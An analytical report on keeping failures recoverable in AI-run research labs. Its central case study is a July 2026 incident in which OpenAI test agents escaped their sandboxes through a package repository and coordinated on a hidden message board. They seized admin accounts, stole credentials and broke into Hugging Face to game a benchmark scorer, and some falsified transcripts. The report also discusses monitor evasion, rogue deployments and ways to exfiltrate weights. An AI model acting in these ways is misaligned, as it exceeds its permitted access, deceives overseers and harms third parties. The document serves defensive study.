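# Recoverability Engineering for AI-Run Research Infrastructure

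## When a failure in an AI-run laboratory can still be undone

Recoverability engineering means designing a system so that people can stop a failure and repair the damage before the loss becomes permanent. Keeping backups is a simple form of it. The problem has become harder in AI laboratories because AI agents now do a large part of the work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands or call services. Most agent errors set work back by an afternoon. A few could do far more damage, and nobody could undo them. For example, if a laboratory's newest model ends up on a stranger's computer, the laboratory has no way to make the stranger delete it.

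Engineers have four main tools against such losses. An egress cap limits how much data may leave a network or data center in a given time. Two-party authorization requires a second, separate party to approve an action before it takes effect. An append-only log lets agents and people add entries, but nobody can change or remove one undetected. A kill switch is any mechanism that stops running computation, on command or by default, whether it acts through software, the network, the power supply or the chip.

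### What agents do in the laboratories

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the agents in its research organization were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort for every workday its people put in. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the people's. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. They now write more of it, and they also monitor training runs and sort out technical problems that researchers used to take to a colleague. They do very little high-level planning, and they still need help. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once.

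Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released similar numbers. The Decoder reports that more than 80% of the code going into the company's production codebase comes from Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated this work for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and used AI largely as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

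A single large job can involve an agent fleet, many agents running at once under one operator, often with shared tools or credentials. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with no researcher steering them. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine without internet access, and reached the shared code repository and database only through a gateway. Whenever an agent tried to run a command or change a file, a classifier screened the step first, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

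Mathematics suits a sealed sandbox, since a wrong proof harms nothing outside it. An agent that launches training jobs needs access to outside systems, which it gets with a credential, a password, key or token that proves to a service that the holder may use it. The agent uses the credential to send requests to the control plane, the software that starts, stops and configures a cluster's machines. The job produces weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. During training, the job also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash loses hours of computing rather than months. An agent with broad enough credentials could overwrite the checkpoints, copy the weights or reconfigure the machines that monitor it. Models have varied widely in how often they seek access they were not given. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos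 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most scenarios could not be solved from inside. Anthropic's Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

### Sudden losses and slow ones

With this many agents at work, some will make mistakes every hour. Whether that matters depends on how much damage one mistake can do before someone corrects it. In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Such a system may behave poorly for a while when its circumstances change, but its developers see the poor decisions and train on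 them, and the behavior changes "before anything irreversibly bad happens".

The essay also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that a single decision can make. Let k be the latency, roughly the number of further decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what it has done so far. The goal is that over T decisions the system falls short of a perfectly aligned one by no more than a constant times ρk√T. The square root matters because it grows more slowly than T itself. Going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 multiplies the number of decisions by a hundred but the permitted shortfall only by ten, so the average loss per decision keeps shrinking. The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only while that product is small next to everything at stake. (The standard proof covers convex training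 problems. Neural networks are not convex, and Christiano's argument that a similar bound should hold for them is a heuristic one.)

Rough arithmetic gives a sense of k in a laboratory. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August, which comes to about 1.3 million an hour. If the whole fleet shares a bad habit, an hour's delay in correcting it could affect a great many decisions. But ρ is tiny for nearly all of them, because a mistake usually means something like a clumsy function or a wasted test run, and fast correction makes such mistakes tolerable.

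For a few decisions ρ is very large, and no latency is short enough because the first wrong decision does the damage. In these concentrated failures, one action or a short series of actions does most of the harm. Examples include deleting the only copy of a dataset, posting a credential in public, and sending weights to an outside server. Other failures build up from many small errors, such as when agents copy a slightly faulty evaluation script from project to project until nobody can trust a year of results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that behavioral quirks that are benign in one agent compound into bad outcomes across many.

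In the essay, Christiano argues that AI could cause huge trouble even in a world full of safeguards that make every big change slow and hard. Things would get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which humans could understand, so people would have plenty of time to respond but wouldn't know that they should.

The low-stakes setting also assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from humans. This assumption fits an AI laboratory badly, because agents that write training code and repair clusters work inside that process. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. A laboratory therefore has to make the assumption hold through engineering rather than take it for granted.

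### The recoverability condition

Christiano's latency is the time to retrain. In an emergency the relevant delay is the time people and machines need to notice a harmful action and halt it. A failure is recoverable if

**time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to completion**

and if a clean copy of whatever the failure damaged survives. Time to completion runs from the start of the harmful action to the point after which nobody can undo it. A failure is irreversible when no available action restores the loss at any acceptable cost.

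In a hypothetical case, an agent told to free disk space starts a script that deletes the checkpoints of a training run, oldest first, one every ten minutes. There are 36 checkpoints, and the run can resume as long as the newest exists, so the time to completion is six hours. An alarm goes off after three hours. The engineer on call needs an hour to work out whether somebody intended the deletions and another half hour to stop the script on every machine where it is running. The deletions therefore stop after four and a half of the six hours, with nine checkpoints left, and the run continues.

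If the script instead deletes one checkpoint a second, the store is empty after 36 seconds, before any engineer has looked at a screen. The laboratory's response is no worse than before, but detection and decision happen at human speed wherever a person takes part in them, while the time to completion depends on how fast a machine can act.

Backups have to cover a longer period than it takes to detect a fault. Suppose a fault silently corrupts a file, the laboratory keeps seven days of backups, and an engineer notices on the ninth day. The engineer can stop the fault at once, but every remaining backup already contains the corrupted file. Backups also have to be inaccessible to the credentials that did the damage, or a script that deletes the checkpoints can delete the backups too.

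Each of the four measures acts on a different part of the condition. Egress caps lengthen the time to completion. A transfer that takes one hour on an open line takes a hundred hours on a line capped at a hundredth of the speed, which gives an on-call engineer much more time to intervene. Caps only help against harms that need a lot of outgoing data. A cap would not have slowed the deletion script, and a password is short enough to pass through any cap that still lets people work.

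Two-party authorization requires approval before an action starts. If the second party refuses, a harmful action never begins and nobody has to stop it in time, which is why approval suits the 36-second script so well. But no staff can approve 1.3 million decisions an hour, so laboratories hand most of the checking to software. At Anthropic, an online monitor checks every agent action before execution, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, as Mint reports. That works out to more than 20,000 blocked actions in the month. The block rate alone doesn't show how many harmful actions got through, and the laboratory still has to catch those in time to undo them.

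A complete log shows which files an agent touched and when, so engineers can identify the last clean backup. Logs also speed up detection, but only if someone reads them, and human attention is scarce. Anthropic's offline monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for additional automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

Kill switches shorten the time to stop. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, offers some reassuring evidence about that time. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have made one robust against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down, or hidden a large one from an active investigation.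 The finding dates from the first half of 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The finding also assumes the company is already looking, so stopping a rogue deployment still depends on detection.

### When safeguards fail together

A laboratory that does not want to rely on any one safeguard can use two in sequence. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss a harmful action is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

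Independence is a strong thing to assume. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, single it out because it can cancel the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry has led the work on it since the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A simple way to put it into numbers, the beta-factor model, uses one extra quantity, β, for the fraction of each safeguard's failures that comes from a shared cause. With p for the probability that a single safeguard fails,

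**probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

The term βp is the chance of a shared fault, which disables both safeguards at once. The squared term is the chance that two unrelated faults coincide. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the sum is 0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.005 + 0.002, or about 0.007. Both safeguards then fail together about once in 140 harmful actions, almost three times as often as under independence, even though nine in ten failures are still independent.

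Adding a third safeguard is a poor remedy if the same cause affects it too. Three independent safeguards would all fail with probability 0.000125. If all three share a tenth of their failures, that probability rises to 0.005 + 0.045³, or about 0.0051, and adding more safeguards that share those failures cannot bring it below 0.005. Keeping two safeguards but cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a fiftieth gives a lower probability, about 0.0034. These probabilities are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any safeguards that fail rarely and share some causes of failure.

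It therefore helps to look for what the safeguards have in common. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that have a high potential to fail together, usually because they are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. These factors apply fairly well to a laboratory too. Two monitors built on the same model in effect have the same manufacturer, and may miss the same problems. A log service and a stop command that both run through one control plane share an environment. Anyone who breaks the control plane slows detection and stopping at once, so two terms of the recoverability condition grow together.

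Martin gives a harmless example of a shared environment. When Anthropic ran its agents together on a single machine, the machine hit its limits at about 100 agents, and the team had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed that shared cause of failure. All thousand agents still shared the gateway, which makes it a convenient place to cut them off, but its failure would also affect them all.

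*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to methods for making models safe in the first place. It compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to see how much their failures overlap. If every technique had exactly the same failure modes, combining them would give no additional protection.

The beta-factor model treats shared failures as chance events with a stable frequency. That assumption is reasonable for reactor pumps but does not carry over to capable agents, which might search for a fault that also disables the backup. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of such an agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore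 judged that current models would find this very hard, because they have to do their hard thinking in written language, which a monitor can read. But this means that several monitors may depend on the same limitation of current models. A model that could plan an attack without writing the plan down would weaken all of them together, and β for that failure would be close to 1.

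## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack flawed software. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software packages from a shared internal repository called Artifactory, and they found ways to reach the internet through it. They also used it to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could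 fool it.

OpenAI later published a timeline that gives the times of many of the events to the minute, in UTC. Anyone can use it to check whether the company's response met the recoverability condition.

### Warnings that did not stop the run

The first signs came months before the breach. On April 20 an agent wrote a file to the repository, and on May 12 another left a note there asking for a file it was missing. On May 26 agents used the repository to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account does not mention stopping the agents in response.

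On June 26 agents gained administrator control of the repository. The next day a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found the agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

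OpenAI has not published their reasons. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking, such as a port sweep, may have looked close to what the agents were supposed to be doing. There may also have been pressure to keep going. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

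The run went on for another week. On June 29 agents ran their own code inside the repository, the earliest instance that OpenAI can confirm. Their activity grew until the repository crashed late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took the repository offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. This was 40 days after the agents first reached the internet and eight days after the advice not to stop. The crash prompted the response, and OpenAI does not mention any reconsideration of the June 27 decision.

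OpenAI brought a rebuilt repository online at 01:16 on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but not what the models had learned in training while it existed. A team had seen the board in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, but in July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant it was.

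The staff probably should have stopped the run on June 27, since that would have ended a week of administrator access, but stopping might not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face. When OpenAI did shut the repository down on July 5, it used only a little of the time this gave investigators. It restarted the repository before anyone in charge understood why so many agents knew the same tricks, and lost control again within two days.

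OpenAI released two accounts of the incident on August 26. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The second wording fits the facts better, because the responders on June 27 already knew what the agents were doing. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to describing the incident as the work of "rogue" agents, because that draws investigators' attention away from the design of the test environment and from management's decisions. The delays before July 7 support this objection, since people had the information and chose to continue.

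### The breach at Hugging Face

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the rebuilt message board. At 04:38 on July 11 agents made a Hugging Face server return some of its secrets. By 05:04 live credentials for the company's production systems were on the board for other agents to use. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day, and at 00:50 on July 13 they downloaded private source code.

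The time to completion for that code was therefore about 44 hours from the first leaked secrets. Hugging Face came fairly close to stopping the intrusion within that time. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort real signals from noise, flagged the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action in Hugging Face's records was at 14:14 on July 13, after its security team had cut network access. That was nearly 58 hours after the first leak, and the code had by then been gone for a little over 13 hours.

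MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes agents rebuilding their access whenever Hugging Face closed one path. The time to stop such an intrusion runs until defenders close the last path, however quickly they close the first. Some of the agents also stopped for other reasons. METR found that many runs ended early on July 12, in two batches that had started at different times, and could not explain why.

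OpenAI's own response was too late to protect the code. Its alert came at 12:03 on July 19, and its responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Detecting the problem, deciding to act and starting to stop the runs took 205 hours from the first leak, more than four times the 44 hours available.

The alert concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face. Agents had turned to that infrastructure, and the monitoring tool picked up unusual requests involving the repository's access rights. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and on July 17 OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026)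 recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, and told OpenAI so. It is hard to say when OpenAI would have connected its agents to the intrusion if they had left its systems alone after July 13.

OpenAI was already using software to monitor models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working, in many training runs and in most internal coding work. These monitors might have helped, but they did not run on the evaluations in this incident. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi calls this a total lack of oversight and argues that OpenAI didn't look, not that the agents worked hard to hide from it. METR did find that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, but they did so to deceive the scorer.

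Whether OpenAI failed mainly at detection or at decision-making depends on when the harmful action began. If it began with the first leak from Hugging Face, detection took nearly all of the 205 hours. If it began on May 26, when agents first left the sandbox, the time to completion for the source code was 47 days. In that case, OpenAI had its first evidence almost at once and spent nearly all of the delay deciding what it meant. The earlier date seems more useful for judging a laboratory, because leaving the sandbox was the violation OpenAI was in a position to see.

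### Five and a half hours on July 19

July 19 is a simpler test of the condition because detection had already succeeded, with an alert at 12:03. At 14:43 agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud service where OpenAI stored them. At 15:59 agents took full control of one of the machines running the repository, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. At 17:34 agents solved one of the evaluation's challenges in the intended way. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

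To protect the secrets, OpenAI had to decide what to do and stop the runs within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert. It took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping them. OpenAI does not break that time down, so it is unclear how much was spent working out what the alert meant and how much was spent finding and halting the right runs.

The 956 secrets included sensor credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reports no attempt to use them against the tool. Depending on their permissions, such credentials might let an intruder silence a sensor or feed it false data. The agents stole them after the alert. If they had done so earlier, they might have been able to prevent it. Keeping the monitoring tool's credentials in the same store as everything else created a possible common-cause failure, since anyone who emptied the store could reach both the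 systems and the tool that monitored them.

### Ten days to stop one family of models

After stopping the active runs, OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym launches by July 20. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of internal research models behind the attack, and the company had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main model involved and for models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

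If every workload had ended by July 23, there should have been little left to stop on July 25. The derived models may account for part of this discrepancy. The last checkpoint is easier to explain, because a copy that few people use is easy to forget, and a laboratory can only shut down the copies it knows about. The table lists the delays at OpenAI and the stage at which most of each delay arose.

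| From | To | Delay | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet, May 26 | Repository offline, July 5 | 40 days | Decision |
| Staff advise against stopping, June 27 | Repository offline, July 5 | 8 days | Decision |
| First leak from Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours | Detection |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19, 12:03 | First stops, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Decision and stopping |
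| First stops, July 19, 17:37 | New launches blocked, by July 20 | Up to 30 hours | Stopping |
| First stops, July 19 | Model family reported shut down, July 23 | About 4 days | Stopping |
| First stops, July 19 | Training and inference stopped, July 25 | About 6 days | Stopping |
| First stops, July 19 | Last known checkpoint shut down, July 29 | About 10 days | Stopping |

Weekend timing may have played a part too. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, as did July 11 and 12, when the agents did most of their work inside Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a cause, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

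### What the two companies could repair

Most of the damage to machines and accounts was reversible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials so that the stolen ones no longer worked. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and verified that its published software was clean. This met the other half of the recoverability condition, the survival of a clean copy. That outcome was not certain, because the agents had gained the ability to make changes. They modified one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached production.

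In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised, then began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage.

On July 13 agents stole the key the repository uses to sign administrator credentials. On July 19 agents running a different internal model found material from that theft in a part of the repository that anyone could read, and used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves. Deleting accounts would not have been enough while the key remained valid, because agents could create access faster than people could remove it. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research container service.

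Rotating a credential prevents further use but does not undo what someone has already done with it. The agents used stolen credentials to download four private code repositories from Hugging Face. They copied a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, into OpenAI's research environment. They encrypted another private benchmark archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset on Hugging Face. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, placed rows from a private dataset in a public one.

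Nobody can undo these disclosures, but some are worse than others. OpenAI is a known company that was cooperating with Hugging Face, so it can find and delete the copies in its own systems. Agents also posted rows in public, where strangers may have downloaded them before anyone took them down. The encrypted archive is presumably safer, provided the key did not leak too. If a copy of its source code has spread further, Hugging Face cannot make the code secret again, but it can look for flaws that a reader might exploit and fix them first.

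In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services run by other companies, two of them only to read. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judges the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and warns that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Restoring a hospital's servers from a clean copy, as Hugging Face could do with its own, would not reverse harm already done to patients.

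### OpenAI's new stopping rules

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, when the company announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for the investigation alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million.

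OpenAI also changed how it decides when to pause model activity. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If the staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

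This reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued because nobody concluded that it had to stop. Under the new rule, a run is paused when there is doubt. If both steps take the maximum time allowed, the pause comes an hour after the system surfaces the activity. Counting from 12:03 on July 19, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. That would have been too late to keep the Hugging Face credentials off the message board, where they appeared after 26 minutes, but it would have left the agents little time to use them.

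The events of June 27 illustrate several gaps in the rule. The 30-minute limit applies to the most severe alerts, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not have counted as one. Staff would also have had to agree on what counts as a false alarm. The June alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but someone could still have dismissed it as normal for that evaluation. Staff are also only "expected" to pause, so they could gradually stop following the rule if it interrupts too much legitimate work. How often it does so depends on the rate of false alarms, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI does report that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored.

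More automated shutdown would close some of these gaps. As of August 26, OpenAI was still building a system to terminate evaluations when the people it pages do not respond within a short time. The company says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It was also still developing a tool that could halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, which would have been useful in late July.

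OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had been back on the internet for about three days before the first leak. But OpenAI acknowledges that it tuned the monitors used in its review with hindsight, to recognize the kinds of behavior that occurred in this incident. An unfamiliar attack would be much harder to catch. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's response and planned fixes were outside the scope of its investigation.

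For a page to help, staff would also have had to stop the run. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. Even with a prompt decision, a day's warning would have left less time than it appears, because OpenAI took up to 30 hours in July to go from its first stops to a complete block on new launches. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the old monitoring as inadequate and leaves open whether the changes are enough.

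Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A better test of OpenAI's new monitoring would be to stage an escape that its designers had not seen and measure how long the staff took to halt every run. OpenAI plans regular automated attacks on its own research environments, which could supply part of that evidence if it publishes the stopping times along with the detection rates.

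## Anthropic's cap on outgoing data and the theft of weights

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took source code, credentials and benchmark files, all small enough to copy within minutes. The weights of a leading model are far larger, usually a terabyte (1,000 GB) or more. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2024 that their size could make them easier to protect than most secrets. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, he proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers running a model. Even an attacker who controlled all of those servers would have to send the weights out through the same cables as everything else. If those cables carried at most 100 GB a day, sending out 1,000 GB would take at least ten days.

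Such a cap is practical only because legitimate traffic is small compared with the weights. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each takes about two bytes to send. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 KB, so a terabyte of weights is as large as 500 million such answers.

A cap is also fairly easy to get right, because enforcing it only requires counting bytes. A monitor that reads agents' commands has to judge what they are for, and a capable agent may fool it. Roy Rinberg, a Harvard researcher who has developed the idea further, thinks the program for a cap could be under 200 lines long. An engineer could also enforce the cap without a program, by installing a cable too slow to exceed it. The draft SL5 security standard would likewise have hardware enforce the limit.

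### Weights larger than everything a model writes

In the most favorable case, everything a model writes in its lifetime takes up less space than its weights. An attacker could then use every byte of outgoing traffic for years and still not have a full copy. Greenblatt gave the example of a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. Greenblatt hoped that compression could shrink each token to a tenth of a bit. All the books would then take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

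Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that a scheme like this could cheaply ensure that nobody steals the weights without getting past the data center's physical security. He estimated about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defense, even without a strong guarantee.

Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because companies were training smaller models and spending more computing power on running them. The increase in computing power spent on running models matters less than it might seem, since much of it goes into reasoning that customers never need to receive.

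Greenblatt's forecast of output has held up better than the forecast of model size. OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of those were output, six months of output would be about 160 trillion tokens, close to the 200 trillion Greenblatt projected for GPT-6. But models are still far smaller than 100 TB. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters (individual weights), which would take up 1.5 to 3 TB. Even if each token carried only a tenth of a bit of stolen data, six months of OpenAI's API output could carry about 2 TB, roughly the size of such a model. A cap on a busy service can therefore delay a theft, but it probably cannot rule one out.

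### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced a cap of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Many of the new controls were already common at other security-conscious companies. The egress controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls as experimental and Anthropic's version as preliminary.

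To set even loose limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and the company reports that this improved its detection and response. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. It also raised the possibility of eventually keeping weights on networks with no outside connection and described the cap as a step toward that.

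In February 2026 Anthropic put egress controls first in a list of ten notable protections for its weights. It said they make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest description than that of its hopes in 2025. The controls were still among the ten in August, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cap has a known weakness. The descriptions from 2025 and February 2026 also omit the size of the cap, so outsiders cannot work out how long it would delay a theft.

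Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop most attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections do not cover state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The second exclusion matters in an AI-run laboratory because an agent that launches training jobs may have much the same access as these insiders.

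### How long a theft would take

The time a cap buys depends on four quantities:

**days to steal = size of weights ÷ (compression factor × daily cap × share of the cap a thief can use unnoticed)**

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them. The table gives some results for a 1,000 GB model. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Compression factor | Daily cap | Share used by thief | Days to steal |
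|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100 GB | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 100 GB | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 10 GB | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 100 GB | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 GB | 100% | 10 |

Without compression, the thief needs 100 days. Compressing the weights tenfold cuts this to 10 days, and lowering the cap tenfold brings it back to 100 days. In July, OpenAI took 205 hours (about eight and a half days) after the first leak at Hugging Face to stop its agents' runs. A response that slow would stop a ten-day theft about a day and a half before it finished, but a one-day theft would finish more than a week before the response.

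Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress weights far more than people had assumed. A defender who plans around the file size on disk will therefore overestimate the time available to stop a theft.

The share of outgoing data that a thief could use is harder to estimate. Greenblatt thought it would be small because both ways of using the channel are conspicuous. One is to generate fake customer traffic, but the thief would have to keep up large amounts of it for a long time without anyone noticing. The other is to hide data in answers to real customers, but that means changing the wording, and customers may notice that the answers have become strange or worse.

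The company can also make stolen pieces harder to combine. Shuffling the order of a model's artificial neurons and rearranging the connections to match doesn't change its answers. If the company does this regularly, pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. The thief then has to use much more bandwidth or undo each shuffle inside the data center, which is hard to do discreetly.

### Customers set the lower limit

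A company cannot lower the cap below what its customers need. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. A cap just high enough for that traffic would let a thief who took over the whole channel steal an uncompressed model in one day.

The estimate could easily be off by several times. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumes that each token takes two bytes, that half the tokens are output, and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. Those figures give about 4 TB a day, not 1 TB. Another rough estimate puts both a data center's daily text and a model's size between 1 and 10 TB. With either estimate, a cap that only just accommodates customers delays the theft of a model's weights by a few hours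 to a few days.

The one-day figure assumes that a thief uses the whole channel, which would leave nothing for customers. One objection is that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, so the important factors are how much spare room the cap leaves for busy periods and how long an obvious attack could go on. Rinberg largely agrees. A thief would more likely corrupt part of the traffic, and with a tenth of it the theft would take ten days. Rinberg still values the one-day figure because it is a bound that holds even if nobody is paying attention.

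The objection is convincing for a busy public service with little spare capacity. It is weaker when there is more spare capacity. If the cap is twice the average traffic, a thief can use the idle half without causing any requests to fail. To address this, Rinberg suggests a limit that allows short bursts but fixes the daily total, though that total still needs some slack for unusually busy days. The objection is weaker still for research clusters, where no customers are waiting for answers. Stopping a problem can also take hours after it is noticed. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from an alert to its first stops.

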